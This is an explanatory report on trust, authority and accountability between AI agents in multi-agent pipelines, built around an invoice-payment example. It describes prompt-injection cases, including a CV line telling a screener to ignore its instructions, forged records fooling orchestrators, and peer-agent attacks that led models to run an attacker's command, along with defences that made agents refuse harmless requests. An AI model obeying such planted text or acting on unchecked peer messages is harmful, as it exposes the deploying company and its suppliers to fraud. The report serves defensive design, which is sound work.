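# Trust between AI agents and the accountability of orchestrators in multi-agent pipelines

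## Agents, orchestrators and the messages between them

A multi-agent pipeline is software in which several AI agents each do part of a job and pass the result to the next agent in a message. Companies build these pipelines for work that used to pass between clerks, such as handling an insurance claim, a travel booking or a batch of invoices. A clerk could usually tell a colleague's request from a stranger's letter, and could lose their job over a bad payment. A company that uses agents for this work has to decide, when designing the pipeline, when one agent may act on another's message and who is accountable for the outcome.

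### What an agent is

An agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it plan, use tools, see the results and continue. The model by itself only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the surrounding software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the loop by turning the model's output into actions and returning the result of each action to the model as text. The scaffold supplies particular tools, memory and connections to other services. With a harness and a tool for opening files, a model can work through a folder of invoices. If a file fails to open, the model receives the error message as text and can try another way. A chatbot, by contrast, answers and then waits for its user, according to *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* from Gradient Institute, the research organisation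 behind the study.

Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from simpler programs by the loop. A program that sends each invoice to a language model once and stores the reply has no loop, so they would not count it as an agent. They also advise firms to consider whether such a simpler arrangement would do the job before using an agent.

### Orchestrators and subagents

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A subagent works on one of the assigned parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post, describes a working example. When a user submits a question, a lead agent draws up a plan and creates several subagents that search in parallel. Each returns its findings, and the lead agent either writes them up or creates more subagents.

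Each subagent has its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, so the orchestrator sees a condensed result instead of the subagent's full working. The subagent, in turn, has little information beyond the orchestrator's assignment and what its own tools return, so the wording of the assignment matters a great deal. Anthropic's engineers found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

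Agents can also interact as peers, where neither assigns work to the other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and has to coordinate with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay.

Among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted for their 2026 study, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in the middle of that year. Coding tools were the exception, since they routinely start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. When firms chained agents together in customer-facing work, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole original context. This leaves less room for misunderstanding than the pipeline below, which splits the context up.

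### A pipeline that pays invoices

A finance officer asks an orchestrator to pay the month's approved invoices. The orchestrator assigns the work to four subagents. A reader agent opens each invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount, the due date and the bank account. A checker agent compares the figures with the purchase orders, the company's records of what it agreed to buy and at what price. A payment agent has access to the bank and makes the transfers. A reporter agent writes the officer a summary.

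Suppose someone posing as a supplier sends an invoice and adds that the supplier has changed banks, so this and all future payments should go to a new account. In a separate case, suppose the reader records a genuine invoice for £4,200 as £42,000.

The checker will probably catch the misread amount, because the purchase order gives £4,200. It would miss the error if the order set no fixed price, as may happen with repairs or electricity. The changed account is harder to catch, because a purchase order may list goods and prices without the seller's bank details, leaving the checker nothing to compare the new account with. In that case the money goes to a thief even though the reader copies the page accurately, the checker matches the amount, the payment agent pays an invoice that passed its check, and the reporter describes the payment correctly. The 2025 study by the Gradient Institute team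 makes the general point that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group.

### Handoffs in free text and in structured form

A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In free text, the reader agent might send the checker agent "Hartley Castings, £4,200, looks fine to pay at month's end, note new bank details." A person would probably ask what "looks fine" means. It could mean that the reader agent compared the invoice with something, or only that the page was legible. If the checker agent assumes the invoice was compared, it may skip its own comparison.

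In a structured handoff, the designers fix the fields in advance, for instance `{supplier_id, invoice_number, purchase_order, amount, currency, due_date, bank_account}`. Ordinary software can then reject a record with an empty field, or with a word where a number belongs, before the next agent acts on it. This is also a convenient point in the pipeline to keep a log.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request in plain prose to a booking agent. The message is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a structured form, the two empty fields would stop the booking until the chatbot asked the contractor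 for the missing details.

They rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures a company can take, and cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. The study's figure does not measure how many of those failures a fixed format would prevent. Some involved withheld information, which required fields can expose, but others involved agents drifting off the task, which a fixed format does much less to address.

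A form also constrains only the format of a message, so a correctly formatted message can still be false. The amount field accepts 42000.00 even if that is the wrong amount, and the account field accepts a thief's account number if it has the right number of digits.

### Principals, permissions and prompt injection

A principal is a party that an agent acts for and whose instructions it should give weight to. The finance officer and the company are both principals. The supplier is not, although its interests still matter. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, draws the same distinction between people whose instructions count and people whose interests count. Anthropic treats a Claude orchestrator as a principal of its subagents, while Reid and colleagues reserve the word for a human or an organisation.

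Permissions are what the surrounding software allows an agent to do, such as open a folder, query a database or send money. They apply regardless of what anyone asks the agent to do. The reader agent cannot make a transfer, however a fraudster words an invoice, because it has no tool for making one. Offices have long separated duties in this way so that nobody can both initiate and approve a large payment, and Reid and colleagues recommend doing the same with agents. The protection is only partial in the invoice pipeline, because the reader agent's output goes to an agent that can pay.

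Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Database software can enforce that separation, so programmers can properly prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands through a form. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the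 Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies abroad, notes that agents inherit the weakness from the models inside them.

The line about the new bank account can cause harm in two ways, which call for different defences. The reader may treat the line as an order and tell the other agents to update the supplier's record, which makes it an injection. Or the reader may only extract the account number printed on the page, as its task requires. The second case is ordinary invoice fraud, which also works on human clerks, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands could miss it.

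### Three settings for the same pipeline

The company's options for dealing with either fault depend on who controls the agents it exchanges messages with. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

**One organisation governs every agent.** The report calls this singular governance. The company sets the permissions of all five agents, fixes the form of each handoff, keeps one log and can stop the whole pipeline. It can also restrict the payment agent to accounts on its own supplier register, so that the agent cannot pay a new account number on an invoice until a member of staff has confirmed it. Governance is still singular if the company rents the underlying model from an outside vendor, because the two then jointly deploy a single agent. The company trusts the agents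 because it knows directly what each one is and who set it up. Its main concern is internal errors, including cascading failure, in which other agents accept one agent's error and carry it into later stages.

Reid and colleagues warn that a company may build its system for human suppliers and customers and place itself in this first setting when a supplier is actually using an agent. The system then includes an agent that the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, so even an emailed PDF invoice would seem to qualify if a supplier's billing agent wrote it.

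**Several organisations share agreed rules.** Suppose the company and its suppliers join a purchasing platform, and the checker can query a supplier's billing agent about an invoice that does not match. The report calls this federated governance. Each firm governs its own agents, while a common agreement and shared technical systems cover exchanges between firms. The company can no longer inspect the agent that answers its query, or reverse a completed payment on its own authority. Even structured messages become less dependable, because two firms may give the same field different meanings. If one firm takes "due date" to mean the day the money leaves and the other takes it to mean the day it arrives, both agents can follow the form and still disagree about whether a payment is late.

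The platform can supply some of what the company has lost: common definitions, a registry that ties each agent to a named firm, a waiting period before payments become final, and a procedure for disputes. Firms then rely on the platform to trust each other's agents. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, are more pessimistic about agents that work across company boundaries. In one case they describe, an attacker compromises one firm's agent and inserts false but plausible data into its output. A second firm's agent acts on the data, and the second firm cannot trace the fault because each firm keeps its own logs. Ko and colleagues want large-scale deployment to wait until such problems are solved. Reid and colleagues think shared infrastructure can make such faults traceable, with each firm signing records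 of its own agents' actions, but this helps only where the firms have agreed to build it.

Purchases with AI agents on both sides were still mostly a future possibility when Reid and colleagues wrote. Their closest example in actual use is Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers' negotiators were still human.

**Agents meet in the open with no common authority.** Suppose an agent that the company has never dealt with writes to the invoice inbox, claims to act for a known supplier and gives a new bank account. No platform vouches for it, and no shared agreement covers disputes. Reid and colleagues recommend that the company assume any such counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. The company can limit its agents to a narrow set of actions, for example accepting invoices from anyone but paying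 only accounts that staff have already verified. Or it can give them more freedom and rely on voluntary standards and public registries to establish who they are dealing with, though most of these are immature. Payment networks have made a start. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

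A company whose pipeline accepts invoices by email from anyone may already be in the third setting, with controls designed for the first. Reid and colleagues treat the setting as the company's choice, made when it decides where to deploy. But their examples of open environments include systems that process documents from outside, because an agent may have written the documents, so the choice may not be entirely the company's.

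In all three, the payment agent eventually receives an instruction to send money to an account. Whose messages should count as a reason to pay? If the payment is wrong, who is accountable: the finance officer, the company that set up the orchestrator, or the developer of the model? How could the company test beforehand whether the checker would catch a single false figure from the reader before it reached the bank?

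## The case against trusting other agents by default

An agent trusts another agent by default when it acts on that agent's message as if a principal had sent it. The payment agent would send £4,200 to an account if the finance officer told it to. If it also sends the money when the checker agent passes on the same instruction, and nothing else confirms the payment, it trusts the checker by default. This applies to claims as well as requests, so the payment agent also trusts the checker by default if it gives the words "account verified" the same weight from the checker as from the officer.

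In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to a broader form of this mistake, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion". No second reader checked how Chu classified the papers, so the attacks may have more varied causes than the survey found.

Under default distrust, a message from another agent does not authorize the receiver to act until it passes a check by the receiver or by ordinary software on the receiver's behalf. If distrust were permanent, no check would be enough, and a payment agent that receives every invoice through another agent could never pay one.

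Distrusting a message in this sense also differs from disbelieving it. Suppose the reader agent has copied a thousand invoices without a mistake. The payment agent then has good reason to believe that the account number it received matches the one on the page, but no reason to think the page is genuine, because the reader agent would copy a forged number just as accurately. A receiver can think a message is very probably true and still look up the account before paying, much as a pharmacist checks the dose on a prescription from a doctor they respect.

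The check has to use a source other than the message. If the payment agent asks the reader to look again, the reader will find the same number because the page has not changed. Comparing that number with the company's own supplier register would show the difference.

Orchestrators are a harder case because Anthropic treats an orchestrator as a principal of its subagents, which seems to exempt its messages from the rule. But an orchestrator's authority comes from the finance officer, and it bases its instructions partly on what its subagents report. A payment agent that pays whatever account the orchestrator names may therefore be acting on text that a thief wrote and a subagent passed to the orchestrator.

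### The argument and the invoice

The case for default distrust has four premises:

1. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data in what they read.
2. An honest agent, correctly identified, may pass on text that an attacker planted, or a mistake of its own.
3. The agent that receives a message often holds permissions that the sender lacks.
4. A model may do for another agent what it refuses to do in other circumstances.

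If these hold, someone who can reach the weakest agent in a pipeline can gain the powers of the strongest.

In the invoice example, the thief who announces a false change of bank needs only the address of the invoice inbox. The thief has no access to the company's own bank, and neither does the reader, the only agent that opens the email. Whether the reader obeys the line in the email or just copies the new account number, the checker receives a genuine message from the reader. Once the amount matches, the payment agent, which can move money, has a checked record from another agent. If it trusts other agents by default, it pays.

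The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. When the reading agent only copies the account number, it hasn't confused instructions with data, and the payment agent receives an ordinary request that it would have no reason to refuse from anyone. That version of the fraud needs only an honest sender and a receiver with access to the bank. Confusion between instructions and data gives the thief more ways in. Extra compliance between agents matters only when a request looks bad enough that the model would otherwise refuse it, so refuting the premise about compliance narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it.

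### Planted commands and false records

Models confuse instructions with data because both arrive in the same context window, as *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) also notes. Even a model that could separate them would still have a problem, because some outside text is supposed to guide the agent. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studied instructions planted in software project documentation, which coding agents have to follow to install anything. Models from all four families in the simulation complied with the planted instructions. An agent that ignored project documentation would be safer but much less useful. Invoices raise a milder version of the same problem. "Payment due within 30 days" comes from someone who is not a principal, yet the pipeline ought to act on it. "Please use our new account" looks like the same kind of request but could be fraudulent.

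Models have become much better at resisting plain injected commands. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 949 multi-agent benchmark tasks containing injected text, and none of the attacks succeeded, even without an added defence. The study warns against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and in large trials, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model tested. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a very small test in which an injection failed in all five attempts but succeeded in three of five when the attackers repeated it up to 15 times.

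A model can also resist a command without removing it. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule to favour a certain brand and refused to act on it, but left it for the user to delete. The rule was still in the agent's memory files in later sessions.

Agents can be more easily misled by false records than by planted instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had agents answer questions about fictional events from a store of files that included one or more forged records. When the forgery was an explicit instruction to automated readers, every system they tried it on resisted. Other versions used a false record, such as a notice correcting an earlier entry. Each false record contained two clues that it was forged. Its date was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record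 had. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from the correction notice, Claude Opus 5 accepted it on 175 of 180 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on all 180.

A careful clerk would probably also accept a correction with nothing visibly wrong with it, so it is hard to blame the models for accepting one. The result suggests that the company should worry more about a new account number in the usual place on the page than about an order to change the supplier's record, which a current model may well catch.

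### Honest senders and powerful receivers

Security researchers sometimes describe an agent as "honest but vulnerable". *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) uses the phrase for an agent that does not intend to go against its user's goals but may mistake malicious content for instructions. Knowing who sent a message is of limited help in this case, because the sender can be who it claims to be and mean no harm while still acting on malicious content.

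Wang and Mannby could see what a subagent leaves out because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, exposes the subagent's reports. They planted several forgeries at once. When Opus 5 opened the files itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim in one. When it delegated the reading to Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, Haiku reported the problem in only 96 of 180 runs, and Opus gave the wrong answer in 75. Haiku had nothing to gain from these omissions, which happened because summarizing drops details.

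Opus was also partly at fault. It still gave the false answer in 21 of the 96 runs where the report included the warning, so passing a doubt along the pipeline helps only if the next agent acts on it.

Defences that protect each agent separately can still fail when data passes between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL, a method of stopping untrusted data from steering what an agent does. With CaMeL on each agent, 0.5% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these attacks depended on data losing its untrusted status on the way from one agent to another. A version of CaMeL that tracked the data between agents stopped them all.

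The premise about permissions is more about how companies build pipelines than how models behave. It is true of the invoice pipeline by design, since only the payment agent can reach the bank. The danger is that the payment agent will use this access to act on whatever the reader agent sends, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) showed that hostile text in a web page or an email attachment could take over the communication within several multi-agent frameworks and get their more powerful agents to run an attacker's code. With GPT-4o, the attack worked in 58–90% of trials, even when the individual agents resisted injection on their own. GPT-4o is an old model, so that rate is out of date, but the attack does not depend on any one agent being easy to fool.

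### Whether models obey other agents more readily

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, ran the experiment closest to the premise about compliance. They took a command that would give an attacker control of the computer and delivered it to each model by three routes:

- **Direct.** An agent with access to a terminal received the text of an infected document, and a request to judge whether any of it was malicious and run it if it seemed safe.
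- **Document.** The command was in invisible text in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question.
- **Peer agent.** One agent read the infected file and called a second agent, which had the terminal.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, 7 of 17 models (41.2%) ran the command when asked directly, 9 (52.9%) when it came through a document and 14 (82.4%) when a peer agent asked. Of the ten models that refused the direct request, eight ran the command for a peer, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. A later version covers 18 models and reports rates of 94.4%, 83.3% and 100% for the same three routes.

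The later figures are higher mainly because Lupinacci and colleagues used six variants of the attack on each model, with up to three runs of each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. That raises the rate for every route and nearly closes the gap that the premise depends on. The attack succeeded at least once on 18 models when it came from a peer, and on 17 when it was a direct request. So the version with the more alarming headline is weaker evidence that models favour other agents. The success rates of single variants are more informative. The most effective variant for the document route worked on 77.8% of models, and the most effective for the peer route worked on all of them.

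The experiment cannot show why the models complied, because the agents' instructions differed between tests. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents is the only possible explanation for the difference in results, since they kept the agents' structure the same. But the agent in the direct test had to consider whether the text was malicious, while the receiving agent in the peer test had a system prompt saying that other agents invoke it "to complete specific operations". A model might comply because a peer asked, or because its own developer had told it that carrying out such requests was its job. One exception to the pattern was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran the command when it came directly or through a document but refused it from a peer.

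A smaller follow-up by Lupinacci and colleagues on three models suggests that an agent's permissions affect whether such an attack succeeds. They replaced the terminal with a tool that only tests a network connection. In the peer test, the receiving agents extracted the network address from the message and dropped the malicious remainder, so the attack failed. When the agents instead had a file-search tool that can also run commands, the attack succeeded on all three models, though they presumably trusted their peers no more than before.

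More recent evidence, however, suggests that models comply less often when a request comes from an AI agent. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, along with control requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. They rewrote 696 of the requests so that the user introduced itself as an AI agent. The models refused the agent more often than the human in every category. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests about power and rose by 43% for the controls. This setting is rather different from that of a payment agent receiving a message from the checker, though, because the agents in the study were strangers asking a chatbot for advice, with no shared task and no tools to operate.

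An experiment on persuasion suggests how both results could be right. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026) tested how often GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 change their answers when another copy of the same model argues against them. Telling a model only that it was talking to another AI raised the rate by about one percentage point. Describing a relationship, such as a long collaboration or a mentor and mentee, raised it by 5 to 20 points with the same arguments. A few rounds of small talk had a similar effect.

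The other party's role seems to matter more than the fact that it is an AI. This is a problem for pipelines, because developers build them by assigning roles. A typical subagent's system prompt describes the other agents as colleagues whose requests the subagent exists to serve.

### What happens when agents trust each other more

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which one agent held confidential information, such as the salaries of a project team, and another needed a small part of it, such as the total for a budget. Xu and colleagues set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded 1,488 conversations. Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed more than the task required.

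The rate rose with trust for all four models. From the lowest trust setting to the highest, it increased from 5% to 41% for a GPT model, from 12% to 50% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 56% for Qwen and from 5% to 71% for Llama 3 8B. Nobody was attacking the agents, which gave away names and salaries while being helpful. The rate was lower in conversations where someone impersonated another party (20%) than in those with urgent or out-of-scope requests (41%), probably because the impersonation was easier to notice.

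The study's trust setting controlled how strictly the first agent verified requests and how much detail it gave, so part of the increase in leakage follows from the set-up. The evidence for the "paradox" in the title, that trust also makes the agents more successful at their tasks, is thin and much weaker than the evidence that trust increases leakage. The success rates the paper gives for Llama 3 8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the graph it cites for them plots over-exposure.

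Buyl and colleagues found that neither an 18-question psychological trust scale nor investment games, in which one model can hand money to another in the hope of a return, predicted how easily a model would give way in an argument. Across 24 ways of building trust, correlations with persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13 for the questionnaire and from −0.26 to −0.04 for the games. An agent that reports being wary of other agents may still be easy to persuade. To find out whether the payment agent over-trusts the checker, a company would have to send it a wrong record and see whether it pays.

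### Newer models and weaker subagents

Most of the alarming rates above come from models that companies have since replaced. If newer models catch planted commands and many forgeries, one could object that default distrust solves a problem that is going away.

Wang and Mannby's main experiment is the best available test of this because it uses current models in two commercial products. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the subagent was Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. For each of 180 questions, the orchestrator either read the files itself or delegated the reading. The table shows how many questions led each arrangement to accept the forgery.

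| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model delegating to weaker | Strong model delegating to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, senior archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not run | 128 | not run |
| Codex, senior archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
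| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not run | 180 | not run |

The first two rows and the fourth partly support the objection, because the strong models hardly ever fell for these forgeries when they read the files themselves. But that is not enough, because a company that tested Opus 5 alone on the archivist's note would measure one error in 180, then get 20 when it deployed the model with a cheaper reader. Delegation itself did not cause the errors, since they disappeared when the subagent was equally strong, and there were none when the store contained no forgery.

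Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, but their results were a little better than that. With several forgeries together, Haiku alone failed on 136 questions and the combined system failed on 75, which put the system between its two members. In Codex, however, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the correction notice almost every time without any help from a subagent, so using a strong model in every position would not have prevented that failure.

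The harm in all these trials was also limited to a wrong answer to a two-option question. Nobody lost money, and the forger gained no permissions. The attack stopped working when Wang and Mannby moved it to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search. They suspect that delegating removes the occasion to verify, since Opus took about half as many steps when it delegated (3.2 against 6.3 with several forgeries). They say they have not shown that it does, because delegating also changes what the orchestrator sees.

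Whether models accept a false report also depends on how it arrives. They accepted the same false report, worded identically, in 102 of 120 trials when it came back as a subagent's result, and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. Orchestrators may therefore be most vulnerable to false reports from their own subagents.

Cheaper subagents are unlikely to go away. Companies use them because reading a thousand invoices with the best available model is expensive. The subagent that reads them is an obvious place to save money, but it also handles text from strangers.

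### When one company owns all the agents

A manager might object that distrust between the five agents in the invoice pipeline seems excessive, because they all belong to the company, which chose the models, wrote the prompts and can read the logs.

An organisation that governs the whole pipeline can largely rule out impostors among its own agents, but the thief's invoice did not require an impostor. In Wang and Mannby's trials, too, a single vendor supplied both models and the product that connected them, and the forger only had to be able to write a file where an agent would read it.

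Agents with the same owner may not all follow the owner's rules. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) compared four ways of organising agents built on GPT-4o. A hierarchical arrangement with a coordinator completed the most tasks (96.8%) but followed the rules least often (38.5%). A single agent that reasoned before each action followed them 72.1% of the time. The study's explanation is that each agent attended to its own sub-task and none kept the whole security policy in view. The arrangements came from different software frameworks, so they differed in more than the number of agents.

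Common ownership does make checks easier. The company already has a register of its suppliers' bank accounts, and the payment agent, or preferably the software around it, can consult the register in a fraction of a second. A company dealing with an unknown outside agent has no such record. Default distrust should therefore be less of a burden inside one company, but the objection doesn't justify abandoning it.

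### What distrust costs

Checks take time, and wary agents may refuse things they should do. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (AAAI 2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After work had begun, they sent one agent a malicious message meant to cause an explosion and observed whether the agents passed it on until one of them carried out its instructions. They tested each of 12 such messages three times for every combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions.

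Without a defence, the laboratory survived 76.7% of the runs. Peigné and colleagues then tested two defences, a general safety instruction in every agent's prompt and a "vaccine", which is a false memory of having correctly handled an unrelated malicious request. Each came in a passive form, in which the agent only refuses, and an active form, in which it also warns the others. In a separate experiment of 5,400 trials, they measured how often agents with each defence still carried out odd but harmless requests.

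| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions raised safety by about 11 percentage points but lowered cooperation by 26 to 35 points. With them, one version of GPT-4o accepted 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. A company that measured only the explosions would have considered the instructions a success. The vaccines did not lower cooperation, although the passive one did not help GPT-4o mini, which stayed at 50%.

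The experiment covers one laboratory, one kind of attack and models that are now old, and willingness to follow odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. Within those limits, telling agents to be suspicious in general made them less cooperative, while one worked example of a refusal gave similar protection without that effect, perhaps because it showed the model what a bad request looks like. The experiment therefore does not support the view that security must always reduce cooperation.

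The four defences changed how readily an agent refuses, but none gave it an independent record to check a message against, so they aren't quite default distrust either. A payment agent can approve an odd request once it has confirmed the account in a register, but if it has only a warning to go on, it has to guess.

Defences that change the system rather than how trusting the agent is also have drawbacks. Xu and colleagues split the confidential information among several agents, which cut DeepSeek's over-exposure from 50% to 39% at high trust but raised it from 12% to 21% at low trust, because the extra exchanges revealed a little information. Adding a guardian agent to review disclosures brought the rates to 40% at high trust and 10% at low trust. Both methods added messages and delay. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, agents that debated each decision followed the rules 70.3% of the time, but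 took 4.2 turns per task, compared with 3.2 for the hierarchy. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports the largest gain. In a six-agent system open to 14 kinds of attack, four changes to the architecture together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the message. A check is worth making when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the message is wrong, d the chance that the check would detect the error, L the loss if nobody detects it, and c the cost of the check. Suppose one in a thousand routine invoices lists a false bank account, a check catches nine in ten of these, and the invoice is for £4,200. The check is then worth up to £3.78, which easily covers an automatic lookup in the supplier register but probably not ten minutes of a clerk's time. If the lookup shows that the account is new, and one in twenty such changes is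 fraudulent, the same calculation gives £189, which is ample for a member of staff to ring the supplier on a number the company already had.

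## Authority, identity and permission in agent messages

When the payment agent receives a message that appears to tell it to send £4,200 to Hartley Castings, it needs to know who sent the message, whether that sender may ask for a payment, whether the account number is right, and whether the message is an instruction or only a report that the amount matched the purchase order. A company that has dealt with one of these questions can easily assume it has dealt with the rest.

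### Four questions about one message

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorisation establishes whether the sender may have the requested action done. Neither establishes whether the content is true, or whether the receiver should treat the message as an instruction or as information.

Confirming a message's sender, the sender's authority, or the accuracy of the message doesn't confirm the other two. If the reader agent asks the payment agent to pay an invoice, the payment agent can be certain who sent the request even though the reader has no authority to order payments. If an email in the finance officer's name orders a payment, the officer has that authority, but anybody could have typed the name. A supplier who writes that an invoice is three weeks overdue may be right, but that doesn't give the supplier authority over the company's bank account. And the officer, properly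 logged in, can give a valid instruction to pay £42,000 after copying the figure from the reader's mistaken record.

A message's grammar does not reliably show whether it is an instruction. "Please pay by Friday" on an invoice is phrased as an order, but the supplier is not a principal, so the pipeline should treat it as information about when the supplier wants the money. "The officer has approved invoice 881" is phrased as a report, but if the payment agent's standing instruction is to pay approved invoices, it triggers a payment just as an order would. Treating a message as information stops it from acting as a command, but does not stop a false report from triggering a genuine command that someone else gave.

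### The rules Anthropic and OpenAI give their models

Anthropic's constitution recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals that build on Claude) and users. Operators and users are defined by their role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity they are, so another copy of Claude can fill either role. An orchestrator acts as operator, user or both towards each of its subagents. It treats the output a subagent returns as a "conversational input", a category that also includes documents, search results and tool results. Any instructions in such an input are treated as information rather than commands. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when doing what the user wants.

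An agent can therefore give instructions to the agents below it in the pipeline, but can only give information to those above it. The orchestrator can tell the reader to open a folder. The reader can report that a page contains a request to change the supplier's record, but it cannot tell the orchestrator to make the change.

An orchestrator's authority over its subagents has limits. Anthropic compares an operator to a relatively trusted manager, whose instructions an employee would follow without being given reasons as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have them. Operators get less benefit of the doubt when their instructions are potentially more harmful. Users get slightly less latitude than operators, though an operator can raise a user's trust up to its own level. Anthropic does not settle when an orchestrator counts as an operator or a user, which could matter if the orchestrator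 tries to change a subagent's default behaviour. It expects to publish more detailed guidance on multi-agent settings.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules, which come only from the Spec, rank highest, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context can override. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs, and quoted or untrusted text rank last and have no authority unless a principal grants it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer passes on a customer's quoted preferences and asks the model to follow them only on matters of style. The model should adopt the requested sign-off and ignore the demand for free shipping.

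In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. An updated chain of command now belongs to the section on faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Some changes are still relevant to pipelines. Under a new note, the model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so a payment agent that may not pay new accounts should not ask a less restricted agent to do it. Under a new section, the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly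 override it. Mowshowitz regrets that change, though it may make little practical difference.

The two companies agree about what a subagent's report is, but for different reasons. Anthropic reasons from the sender's role and asks Claude to use discernment when roles are unclear. In OpenAI's 2025 edition, authority depends on the slot in which a message arrives, and the developer's software chooses the slot. Code that delivers the orchestrator's assignment as a user message gives it a user's authority. If the same code pastes the reader's report into a user message as plain text, the report may gain that authority too. Developers can easily make this mistake because OpenAI describes the user slot as partly a catch-all for data. OpenAI advises them to put untrusted material in specially marked blocks, or failing that in a data format such as JSON, whose contents carry no authority by default.

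Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and training only approximates that behavior. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Models' compliance with peers varied considerably in the experiments above, so a company that moves money would want to enforce some of these rules in ordinary software as well.

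### Signatures and agent identities

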